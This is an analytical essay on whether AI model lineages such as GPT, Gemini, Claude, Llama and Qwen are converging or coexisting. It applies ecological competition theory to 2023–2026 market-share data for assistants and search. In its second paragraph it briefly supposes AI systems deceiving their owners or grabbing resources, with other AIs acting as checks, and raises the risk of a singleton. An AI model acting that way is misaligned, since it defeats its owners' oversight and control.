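# Do AI markets converge on one model lineage? The evidence of 2023–2026

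## What exclusion and coexistence would look like in AI market data

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and produce software. Between 2023 and 2026, several families of them competed for the same users, developers and computing power, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Some are closed models, which customers can use only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Others are open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run after downloading their weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. Companies and researchers have tracked these models' users, downloads, leaderboard rankings and the amount of text they processed. The question is whether these data show one family displacing the rest, several families settling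 into separate uses, or continued turnover with no stable pattern yet.

Whether AI markets converge on one model lineage matters to buyers, because a single supplier can raise prices. It also matters for AI safety. Some people expect AI systems to keep one another in check. They argue that if one system deceives its owners or grabs resources, other systems, built by different people for different purposes, will notice and resist. That argument requires several model families to survive competition. If only one survives, the system doing the checking and the system under suspicion will be close relatives, and the world may be nearer to a singleton, in which one agent or one coordinated group makes the decisions at the highest level. The survival of several families would not make the argument sound, because they might all share the same faults.

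### What counts as a lineage

A lineage here means a developer's successive models and the models that other people derive from them. A model version is one released model within a lineage, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's. A derivative is a model made by adapting another model's weights, for example by fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. If a hospital fine-tunes a Qwen model on medical notes, the result belongs to the Qwen lineage, even if the hospital gives it a different name.

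The biological term "lineage" fits derivatives better than it fits a developer's own releases. A fine-tuned model starts from a copy of its parent's weights, but a developer often trains its next flagship from scratch. The staff, training data, methods and code carry over, and sometimes so does text that the older model wrote. Some of this also passes between developers, because researchers change employers and publish their methods, and a developer can train on the output of a rival's model. Counting lineages by developer and by weights is therefore a convention that makes market records readable, but two lineages counted this way may still behave much alike.

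### Gause's tubes and Hardin's principle

Competitive exclusion is the loss of one competitor because another does better on the same limiting resource, the one whose shortage stops growth. Gause reported the classic demonstration in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), using two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that live in water and eat bacteria. He put twenty animals of one species, or twenty of each, in tubes of salt solution with a fixed dose of one kind of bacterium, which could not multiply there. Every day he renewed the liquid and food, and removed a tenth of the contents to count the animals. He followed 21 such tubes for 25 days, some of them with a third kind of protozoan. Each *Paramecium* species grew to a plateau when alone, but *P. aurelia* drove out *P. caudatum* when they were together.

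The order of events matters when reading AI data. Both populations grew for about eight days because there was still uneaten food, and at the start *P. caudatum*, the eventual loser, grew better alongside *P. aurelia* than it did alone. It began to shrink only when the two species together were eating all the food. In a later run with a smaller ration, Gause could calculate how much of the food the two species were using. The ration supported 105 units of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum*, measured by volume, so a unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day the mixed tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*, which together needed as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia*. The two species were now using the whole ration, and *P. aurelia* began to displace *P. caudatum*.

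An observer on day three would have seen two thriving species. A market whose total use multiplies every year is in a similar state, so rising user numbers are weak evidence that a lineage will last. The lineage's market share is better evidence, particularly in a type of use that has stopped growing.

A generation later, Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, gave the principle its usual wording, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", and acknowledged that all four words were ambiguous. The principle holds that if two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. Hardin's illustration was a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01. Whenever their joint funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from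 each in proportion to what each holds. This leaves the ratio between the accounts unchanged, but the difference in interest keeps shifting it, so the depositor with the higher rate ends up with everything. Starting from equal accounts, that depositor would take about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent of the money. When a competitor's advantage is small, exclusion can be so slow that it looks like coexistence in a short record.

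Hardin suspected that economists might have had the idea first. He cited the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who argued in 1883 that if two merchants sell identical products, whichever cuts the price takes all the business. This is the worst case for AI developers, and it applies to the extent that customers see their models as interchangeable.

Hardin conceded that ecologists can reconcile the principle with either outcome when they put two similar species together. If one dies out, they count this as confirmation. If both persist, they conclude that the species must have differed in some unnoticed way, and look for the difference. Hardin thought this was acceptable because nobody can test Newton's first law in isolation either, and because the habit forces people to explain each case of apparent coexistence. A reply in *Science* a few months later, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), dismissed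 the principle as a "trite maxim" that might lead people to neglect important evidence. This danger is real for AI markets, where it's easy to see five surviving lineages and infer five niches. Evidence for a niche must be independent of the survival it is meant to explain, such as what customers use each model for and what they do when its price changes.

The principle also doesn't predict which competitor wins. Hardin described more than a decade of experiments in which Thomas Park and colleagues kept two species of flour beetle in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions, which one died out varied between trials. Gause and two colleagues found something similar with *Paramecium*. *P. caudatum* multiplied faster without the bacterium whose waste had held it back, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Which species had the advantage depended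 on which of these two factors was decisive. The AI counterpart would be a market in which one lineage wins if customers mostly want capability and another wins if they mostly want low prices.

### Niche partitioning

In niche partitioning, competitors coexist because they rely on different resources or uses. In Gause's 1935 experiments, the same *P. caudatum* that lost to *P. aurelia* persisted alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. The standard explanation, given in Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, is that *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* both fed mainly on floating bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast.

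Even this case is more complicated than the textbook version. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* points out that *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its body. The algae may feed it sugars, and they make chemicals that may act on its competitors. Biologists have known since the 1930s that the two species coexist, but decades later they were still designing experiments to find out why. An analyst with a few years of market-share data should expect explaining coexistence among AI models to be at least as hard.

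In passages that Hardin quotes, Darwin argued that a new form competes hardest with its closest relatives and tends to exterminate its own parent. Modern work gives the general idea some support. Gunasekaran's *Who Stays, Who Goes* summarises a model by Serván and colleagues, checked against grassland data, in which species with more shared history and more similar traits competed harder, so fewer of them could coexist. Species that had developed new traits early survived more often. For language models, this suggests that a new release usually displaces the same developer's previous version first. The disappearance of a version is therefore poor evidence that its lineage is disappearing, and the two need to be counted separately.

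### The rarity test

Two competitors can be present together for a long time without any mechanism that maintains both. Ecologists call coexistence stable when each competitor tends to recover after becoming rare. In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Chesson distinguishes equalizing mechanisms from stabilizing ones. Equalizing mechanisms reduce the average fitness difference between competitors, but only stabilizing mechanisms, which make each competitor limit itself more relative to how much it limits the others, can secure stable coexistence.

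If the leading developers' models became almost equally good, that would be an equalizing change. It would slow exclusion, but it would not specifically help a lineage when it is small. A stabilizing mechanism would make a leader's growth hurt the leader more than its rivals. One possible mechanism is a shortage of computing power that forces the leader to ration its service. Another is large customers who refuse to depend on one supplier and seek a second as soon as the first becomes dominant.

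The Lotka–Volterra equations, which date from the 1920s, make the test exact for two competitors. In the notation of Biology LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, with both sides multiplied by population size, they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two competitors, and r₁ and r₂ are their maximum growth rates. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the size each would reach alone. The coefficient a₁₂ is the effect of one unit of competitor 2 on competitor 1's growth, relative to the effect of one more unit of competitor 1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two units of competitor 2 limit competitor 1's growth as much as one more unit of competitor 1 would.

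When competitor 1 is very rare and competitor 2 is at its carrying capacity, N₁ is close to zero and N₂ equals K₂, so competitor 1's growth per head is r₁(1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁). That is positive only if a₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. Likewise, a rare competitor 2 can grow only if a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. When both conditions hold, the populations settle at (K₁ − a₁₂K₂)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁) for competitor 1 and (K₂ − a₂₁K₁)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁) for competitor 2.

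If K₁ = 100 and K₂ = 80, the thresholds are 1.25 for a₁₂ and 0.8 for a₂₁. When both coefficients are 0.5, both are below their thresholds, and the populations settle at 80 and 40. When both are 0.9, a₁₂ is still below its threshold but a₂₁ is above its own. A rare competitor 2 then has a growth factor of 1 − 0.9 × 100/80, or −0.125, when competitor 1 is at its full population of 100, so competitor 2 dies out and competitor 1 remains at 100. Competitor 2 is excluded only because the overlap is greater, since each competitor would still reach the same population on its own.

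To coexist, each competitor must limit itself more than it limits its rival, with every effect measured as a fraction of the affected species' own maximum growth rate. *Direct competition and mutualism*, a chapter of an online ecology course, measures effects this way. Biology LibreTexts warns that the rule is wrong as textbooks usually state it, and gives a case in which a species slows its rival's growth more than its own and the two still coexist. In the chapter's example, one unit of competitor 1 reduces competitor 1's growth by 1 percent of its maximum. At an overlap of 0.5, that unit reduces competitor 2's growth by only 0.625 percent of its maximum. At an overlap of 0.9, the reduction is 1.125 percent, so competitor 1 limits its rival more than itself, and the rival disappears.

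In his *Paramecium* experiments, Gause set the competition coefficients at 1.64 and 0.61, based on how much food each species ate. These are exactly the ratios of the species' carrying capacities (105/64 and 64/105). Two species that share one food and interact in no other way are on the boundary between coexistence and exclusion, where neither has an advantage when rare that would help it recover. Gause also removed a tenth of the animals each day, which decided the outcome in favor of *P. aurelia* because it bred faster and replaced the losses sooner.

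If both coefficients exceed their thresholds, say 1.5 each in the example, neither competitor can grow against the other when it starts out rare. One of them is eliminated, and which one depends on their starting numbers. Ecologists call this outcome founder control. It would describe well an AI market in which early users bring in data, revenue and add-on software that make the leader so hard to dislodge that even a better newcomer fails.

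For two competitors, growth from rarity on both sides is enough to establish coexistence, as *Permanence via invasion graphs* recounts. With more than two, Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) stress in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* that positive growth from rarity for every species does not guarantee that they all persist, especially in communities with many species. The test also assumes that the remaining species carry on as before when one is lost, but that loss can cause others to disappear too.

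The number of resources does not reliably limit how many competitors can coexist. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. They also showed that earlier proofs, which held that species at a stable equilibrium could not outnumber the limiting factors, relied on very restrictive assumptions about how growth responds. So even if language models have three main uses, it does not follow that at most three lineages can coexist.

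### Concentration and the effective number of lineages

Market records usually contain shares and rarely coefficients. The standard summary of shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the competitors' squared shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market. With shares as fractions, the HHI is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. A monopoly scores 1 on this scale, and a market of very many small firms scores close to 0. The department uses whole percentages, so it writes 0.26 as 2,600.

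Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of lineages, which is the number of equal-sized lineages that would produce the same concentration. The department's four firms have an effective number of about 3.8. If their shares were 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the HHI would be 0.52 and the effective number 1.9, even though there would still be four firms. The two populations of 80 and 40 in the worked example have an effective number of 1.8.

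American regulators consider a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.18, which corresponds to fewer than about 5.6 equal competitors. They use this threshold to evaluate mergers, and crossing it doesn't mean that lineages are being excluded. Five equal lineages would have an HHI of 0.20 and count as highly concentrated, but they might still satisfy someone who wants AI systems to check each other.

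A single HHI also omits which lineage holds which share and what each lineage is used for. If four lineages swap places every year, the index can stay at 0.26 throughout. Or suppose half of all use is coding and half is conversation. The overall HHI is 0.5 if one lineage has all the coding and another has all the conversation, but it is also 0.5 if the two lineages split each use equally. Only separate figures for each use can distinguish the first market, which is perfectly partitioned, from the second, where the lineages compete directly in both uses.

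### Three hypotheses

The comparison below lists the observations expected under each of three hypotheses about the AI market. Substitution here means that customers switch from one lineage to another when prices or quality change. Multihoming means that the same person or firm uses several competing models.

| | Convergence on one lineage | Stable partitioning | Unsettled turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
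| Shares | One lineage gains in use after use; the effective number falls towards 1 | Shares differ sharply between uses and hold steady within each; the overall effective number levels off above 1 | Shares swing within the same use; the effective number has no lasting trend |
| Turnover | Changes of leader become rarer and then stop | Each use keeps its leader | The lead changes often |
| Substitution | Customers move to the leader and stay | A better model for one use draws few customers from another | Customers follow the latest release or price cut, and many multihome |
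| Recovery from rarity | Small lineages keep losing share everywhere | A lineage that slips regains share in its own use | Some lineages recover, after a new release or a price cut |

Much of the available evidence fits more than one column. An effective number of three at a single date is compatible with all of them, since convergence may be under way but unfinished. A long series of dates and a breakdown by use both help to distinguish them. Multihoming is also ambiguous evidence. A programmer who pays for one model to write code and another to draft letters is a small instance of partitioning. One who keeps two subscriptions for the same job, and sends each task to whichever model did better last week, can switch with almost no effort, which favours turnover and perhaps eventually convergence.

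Recovery from rarity is the most informative row and the easiest to misread. A lineage that falls to 2 percent and climbs back to 15 because its developer released a far better model is effectively a new competitor. Its recovery shows that the lead is open to challenge, but not that being small helped. A lineage that regained share with much the same product, because the leader had neglected or overcharged some group of customers, would be clearer evidence of stable partitioning. Such cases will probably be scarce because models change so often.

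Turnover, unlike exclusion or coexistence, depends on how fast conditions change. *Why winners sometimes take all, and sometimes don't*, an article in the business newsletter Every and not a strong source, relays an idea that the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson proposed in 1961 to explain why so many species of plankton share the same water. The better competitor displaces the others if conditions stay stable for long enough, but if conditions change about as fast as the competitors reproduce, no advantage lasts long enough to produce a winner. For language models, the comparison is between the time customers take to switch and the time until the next important release. On this account, turnover lasts only as long as releases keep coming from different developers. If releases slowed down or came from only one developer, the same market could start to converge.

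### Where the analogy strains

Lecture notes from the University of Northern British Columbia list constant carrying capacities and competition coefficients among the equations' assumptions. These aren't constant in the AI market, because competitors can see what is happening and respond. Unlike *P. caudatum*, which could not decide to switch to yeast, a developer that is losing the consumer market can turn to selling to programmers, which reduces its overlap with the leader. Or it can copy whatever made the leader popular, which increases the overlap and narrows the gap in quality. Copying therefore tends to equalize and destabilize at once, so its net effect on the number of survivors is hard to predict.

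Hardin noted that a firm that doubts it will win can avoid competing directly by forming a cartel with its competitors, lobbying for laws that restrain price-cutting, or selling a slightly different product protected by patents and copyright. He also noted that societies pass anti-monopoly laws to stop competition from reaching its natural end. Stable market shares might therefore reflect regulation or tacit agreement, even without any niches.

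The ecological analogy is weakest when it comes to funding. An animal that eats less than it needs dies, but a developer whose revenue falls short of its costs can keep training models and giving them away for years by raising capital or drawing on the profits of a parent company's other businesses. Its lineage is then like a population restocked from outside, which has not passed the rarity test even if it survives. Ecologists also describe an Allee effect, in which a population can grow only above some minimum size. The cost of training a leading model may create such a minimum, so a lineage with a good product but too few customers to pay for the next model could disappear even though it would have survived at a larger scale.

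The test also assumes that the rare competitor's rivals are at a steady state. They never are in a market that keeps expanding, so the closest available substitute is the competitor's growth relative to the market. If a lineage with 1 percent of use doubles its volume while the market triples, its share falls to 0.67 percent.

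## Consumer assistants and search

Consumer assistants are apps and websites where people type or speak a request and a language model answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and has led this market since, but estimates of its share in 2026 range from under half to more than four-fifths. Most people use assistants for free and could switch within a minute. If the models were interchangeable, little would stop them from leaving ChatGPT for a better rival.

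### ChatGPT's share since 2023

ChatGPT had little competition at first. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, lists launch dates for ChatGPT and four rivals. Only one of the rivals, the search assistant Perplexity, was open before March 2023. Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude opened their websites that month, and xAI's Grok followed in November. ChatGPT had an iPhone app nine months before Gemini and a year before Claude. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 but ran it on an OpenAI model, so OpenAI's lineage was even closer to a monopoly than ChatGPT was.

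ChatGPT has lost share since at least the start of 2025 in every series that covers the period. Its share of assistant users fell from 65.3 percent in December 2024 to 52.8 percent a year later and 46.4 percent in May 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower collected by Digital Applied (2026). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), which counts website visits, shows ChatGPT's share falling from about 76 percent in June 2025 to roughly 53 percent in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9 percent to 27 or 28 percent. Fortune (2026) reported app data from Apptopia in which ChatGPT fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in early 2026.

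ChatGPT's audience kept growing while its share fell. Its app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Its use grew less steadily. The newsletter Media, Ads + Commerce cites Sensor Tower data in which ChatGPT's worldwide sessions rose 20 percent from July 2025, but only 3 percent of that came after the start of 2026, and American sessions fell 2 percent.

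The decline may also have paused. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily app users in the United States rose in June 2026 for the first time in eleven months. ChatGPT lost 1.7 percent of its daily users that month, but its share rose because some rivals lost a larger percentage of theirs. Grok's market share fell from 10.6 to 8.7 percent.

### Why one estimate is 46 percent and another 81

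In June 2026 Sensor Tower published shares of 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude. Five months later EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported, based on Similarweb data, that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September, and that none of the other five reached 10 percent. ChatGPT can't have gained 35 points in four months, so the two firms must be measuring different things.

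Sunil (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time*, gives the monthly user counts behind Sensor Tower's market shares: more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by its share gives 2.37, 2.39 and 2.38 billion, so all three shares have the same denominator. These figures don't show whether that denominator is 2.4 billion different people or a sum that counts someone who uses three assistants three times.

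The denominator is almost certainly the sum of each brand's users, so a person who uses two brands is counted twice. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) defines the underlying metric, True Audience, as the users of one brand after removing duplicates between its app, mobile site and desktop site. The definition doesn't mention removing duplicates between brands. If the denominator counted each person only once, more than half of the world's assistant users would not use ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with survey evidence from the United States. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults said they had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent* reports from the same survey that about half had used any chatbot, so nearly nine in ten American chatbot users had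 used ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's share in Pew's figures also depends on the denominator. Forty-four percent of adults use ChatGPT, which is nearly 90 percent of the people who use chatbots. Because many people named more than one chatbot, the percentages for the seven chatbots add up to 116, and ChatGPT accounts for 38 percent of that total.

An assistant's share of summed users can fall even if none of its users leave. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100 percent to 67 because those 50 are counted twice. This probably explains some of ChatGPT's decline in the Sensor Tower series.

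Graphite counts sessions, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times is counted ten times. Dividing its September sessions by Sensor Tower's May users gives about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user. Gemini had less than a tenth of all sessions, so its users averaged at most 11 or 12. The two firms used different methods and their data are months apart, but the fivefold gap is too large for these differences alone to explain.

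Part of the gap reflects heavier use of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts monthly time per user at about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these by the user totals gives ChatGPT 71 percent of the time people spend on the three, compared with 55 percent of their summed users. Heavier use therefore accounts for about 16 of the 26 points between 55 and 81 percent.

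The rest probably comes from how sessions are defined in Graphite's data. A web visit lasts until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, so several quick questions can make up one visit. An app session is a period of actual use, so the same questions on a phone may count several times. This favours whichever assistant people use mostly on phones. ChatGPT has only about 53 percent of web visits in Similarweb's data. Graphite's earlier study found that apps accounted for 83 percent of AI use, and if that still held in September 2026, ChatGPT must have had around 87 percent of app sessions to reach 81 percent overall. Graphite compared Similarweb's web figures with traffic records from real sites and found that they mostly agreed well, but it acknowledged that it could not check the app figures, which matter most here.

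The two firms also cover different products. Graphite covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, but not Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI, which 17 and 14 percent of American adults, respectively, told Pew they used. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* notes that Sensor Tower's mobile data exclude Chinese app stores, so its worldwide shares are a poor guide to China. Both firms also have a commercial interest in the market they measure. Sensor Tower sells market data to app companies and advertisers, who have more reason to buy it when a market is changing. Graphite advises companies on being found through search engines and chatbots, and its chief executive states in the study that he has a financial interest in arguing that both are large and growing.

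The table shows the effective number of competitors under each measure. Where a publisher doesn't report every share, the table gives a range or limit that covers every possible split of the unreported remainder.

| Source and date | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults who ever use each chatbot, summed | 38% | 21% | 5% | 4.3 |
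| Sensor Tower, May 2026 | Monthly users of each brand, summed | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| Similarweb, May 2026 | Website visits | about 53% | 27–28% | not given | at most 2.8 |
| Sensor Tower, users multiplied by minutes | Time spent on these three only | 71% | 20% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Graphite's estimate, September 2026 | Web visits and app sessions | 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 1.5 |

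User counts better show how many assistants have an audience large enough to build on. A lineage with 245 million monthly users is unlikely to disappear soon for lack of customers. Sessions and minutes better show whose model answers the public's questions on a typical day, and by those measures the consumer market is close to having one dominant supplier and a fringe of smaller ones. They are also closer to a test of competitive exclusion, since assistants compete for attention. None of these measures captures how much work a model does per session. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that a model can process far more text over the same number of sessions, for instance because models that reason at length write longer responses.

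The direction of change depends less on the measure. ChatGPT had 65.3 percent of summed users in December 2024, which alone contributed 0.43 to the HHI, so the effective number was at most 2.3. By May 2026 it was above 3. Graphite's figures also show a rise, from at most 1.25 in the last quarter of 2025, when ChatGPT had 89.4 percent of sessions, to 1.5. The Graphite comparison is less reliable because the later edition adds DeepSeek, and its growth rate implies about 55 billion sessions in September 2025, whereas the earlier edition put the monthly total at 45 billion. Some of the fall in ChatGPT's share from 89 to 81 percent may therefore reflect a change in the data.

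These numbers all describe products, and different products can share a lineage. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and counting Copilot's users as OpenAI's cuts the effective number in Pew's data from 4.3 to 2.9.

### Do people use different assistants for different things?

*Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, argues for something like niche partitioning. It describes ChatGPT as relying on its early start and scale, Gemini as a way for Google to defend its other products, and Claude as a premium product with a small audience that pays well. But these are business strategies, and they could all target the same requests from the same people.

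There is reasonably good evidence that Claude's customers differ. Its revenue per American mobile user rose from under $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower, and Sunil reports that 13 percent of its users pay for a subscription. Its users are also unusually young. Pew found that 10 percent of adults under 30 used Claude, compared with 1 percent of those over 65, a proportionally steeper drop than ChatGPT's, from 61 percent to 19 percent. Some of the paying customers are presumably programmers, whose choices belong more to the market for coding tools.

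Which assistant people use may also depend on the subject. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on* (locaihost_data, 2026), a blog post, uses Similarweb figures for 2,429 large websites in September 2026. ChatGPT sent 83.5 percent of the visitors who came from chatbots at a typical university site, but 39.6 percent at news sites. Claude did relatively well at software sites and Perplexity at news sites. The post is a weak source, and referrals count only clicks on links, so they miss most of what people do with an assistant.

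Few American consumers regularly use more than one AI assistant, which suggests that most don't match assistants to tasks. Apptopia found that 86 percent of American chatbot users regularly used one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11 percent used two and 3 percent used three or more, counting only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. Its earlier count, which included apps people had opened only once, found that one in five users had more than one. Fortune took that figure as a hint that companies could carve out niches, but the stricter count weakens that evidence. Adam Blacker, who wrote the Apptopia brief, thinks most people don't need a second assistant because the models are so similar and new features spread between them so quickly.

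Similarweb's estimates also show limited overlap. Salience, a British marketing agency, reports them as audiences of 494 million for ChatGPT, 310 million for Gemini and 86 million for Claude, with 29 million people using all three. But those 29 million are about a third of Claude's users, so people often use Claude in addition to the other two. Similarweb's totals are far below Sensor Tower's, which is another reason not to mix the two firms' numbers.

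Apptopia also compared how much time people spent in their existing app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a new one. It studied four combinations of existing and new app among ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and in three of them people spent more time in the existing app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who then spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT. The study had no comparison group of people who downloaded nothing, and people may try a second assistant at a time when they need assistants more. Still, customers don't seem to abandon one model as soon as they find a better one.

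Some customers do switch in bursts. Sensor Tower found that particular events often prompt switching, and Sunil mentions a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls over OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reports that Claude's share of chatbot web traffic nearly tripled in a single month, from 2.2 to 6.02 percent. A lineage that small can evidently recover quickly, but Claude's gain probably came from its rival's bad publicity or its own improvement, so the gain doesn't pass the rarity test.

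Consumer use thus looks more like habit than partitioning. Most people use one assistant, and for most of them it is the one that came first. This resembles founder control, but not in its pure form, which would have prevented Gemini and Claude from growing as much as they have against an established leader.

### Who answers the public's searches

In search, AI assistants compete with Google's long-standing monopoly. Google now puts AI Overviews, which are short written answers, above the links on many results pages, and offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. ChatGPT can search the web during a conversation. Perplexity, the best-known specialist, builds its product around answers that cite their sources.

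Graphite made the most ambitious attempt to put assistants and search engines on one scale. It counted only the share of ChatGPT sessions that resembled search, using a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers that classified 51.6 percent of consumer messages as "asking" for information or advice. By this measure, Google's share of worldwide search fell from 89 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and ChatGPT's reached 20 percent. In the United States, Google had 75 percent and ChatGPT 12 percent in late 2025.

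The estimate depends heavily on that one fraction. Someone who asks how to handle a difficult conversation with a manager is "asking", but might never have typed the question into Google, and Graphite described the adjustment as an upper bound. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages now seek information, a narrower category than "asking". Replacing 51.6 percent with 20 percent, with everything else unchanged, would cut ChatGPT's worldwide share of search from 20 percent to about 9 percent. Graphite's November 2026 update no longer compares AI with search engines because Graphite can't do so reliably, according to *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026).

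ChatGPT has also taken less from Google than its growth might suggest. Visits to Google rose by 0.8 percent in 2025, according to a separate study by Graphite, and The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google. People do seem to be spending less time on search sites. In Sensor Tower's data, combined hours on browser and search-engine sites fell by 7 percent in 2025, although hours on the web as a whole also fell by nearly 5 percent. In Gause's terms, the shared resource has not yet run out, and competition over search may have barely begun.

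Google's AI search answers change the comparison between lineages because they run on Gemini. Graphite found AI Overviews on roughly 30 percent of searches, and Similarweb more recently found them on nearly 40 percent in the United States. Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. If 30 percent produced an overview, Gemini models would be supplying about 125 billion answers a month. In October 2025, ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day for all purposes, or about 75 billion a month.

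So the Gemini lineage may already answer more consumer requests than OpenAI's does. The calculation is crude because the 30 percent may not hold worldwide, Google can reuse an answer for a common query, and nobody knows how many people read the overviews. Overviews also appear whether or not users want them, so counting them doesn't measure preference. But market shares for assistants exclude them, and a count of lineages that ignores them will overstate OpenAI's lead.

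Perplexity's record is a test of whether specializing in search can sustain a separate business. It has less than 5 percent of summed users in Sensor Tower's data. Its monthly app users in the United States grew by 94 percent in the year to May 2026, slightly faster than ChatGPT's 87 percent but much slower than Claude's 349 percent and Meta AI's 435 percent. On the web, the time each American visitor spent with Perplexity stayed at 1.8 hours a month between early 2025 and early 2026, while the time spent with Gemini rose from 1.2 hours to 3.1.

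Perplexity ought to do best in referrals, because it cites its sources. Search Engine Land tracked a group of websites and found that Perplexity accounted for 8.9 percent of their visits from AI assistants in December 2025, compared with about 84 percent for ChatGPT. By May 2026 ChatGPT's share had risen to 92.4 percent, leaving 7.6 percent for all other assistants combined. The set of sites is limited, and such figures can change quickly. In the same data, visits from ChatGPT halved in one month of 2025, probably because of a change to the model. People may also use Perplexity differently. In Sensor Tower's travel data, its users went on to the comparison sites Kayak, Skyscanner and Priceline nearly twice as often as users of other assistants, though apparently few people use Perplexity this way.

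Perplexity won't add a model lineage even if it prospers. It made the early 2025 version of its own model, Sonar, by further training Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, so that version belongs to the Llama lineage. Paying subscribers can instead choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Perplexity's product is the search system around the model, and the company can switch models whenever a better or cheaper one appears. More companies like it could emerge without making the underlying models more diverse. They might even speed up convergence, because a firm choosing models for millions of users will notice a better one sooner than the users would.

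AI search has a second shared dependency, the index, which is a search engine's stored catalogue of web pages. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites the marketing firm Semrush's finding that AI platforms rely on traditional indexes such as Google's and Bing's. Two assistants with unrelated models may therefore read the same pages and repeat the same errors.

### Defaults, bundles and device deals

Google owns the most used search engine, the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, which give it ways of reaching people that OpenAI lacks. Gemini's share of chatbot web visits rose from 6 to about 25 percent in a year. The Decoder names Google's aggressive promotion on Android as the likely cause, including notifications that send search queries into Gemini chats. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had also been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on Samsung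 phones.

American courts had already examined the same tactic in search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine. It had spent more than $26 billion on such payments in 2021. By the time Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025, chatbots had become serious competitors, and this influenced his decision. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts, and extended the ban to the Gemini app so that Google couldn't repeat in AI what it had done in search. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The final judgment limited default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

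The ruling has mixed implications for how many lineages survive. Competitors with access to Google's data could build better search products without depending on Google, and phone makers are free to install a second assistant. But Google may still outbid everyone for the first position, and few companies can match its budget.

In December 2024 Apple's assistant, Siri, became able to pass questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini, including those behind a new Siri. An iPhone owner may therefore use Gemini daily without choosing it or seeing its name. Sensor Tower and Graphite count use by brand, so their figures for Gemini's share would not include this use.

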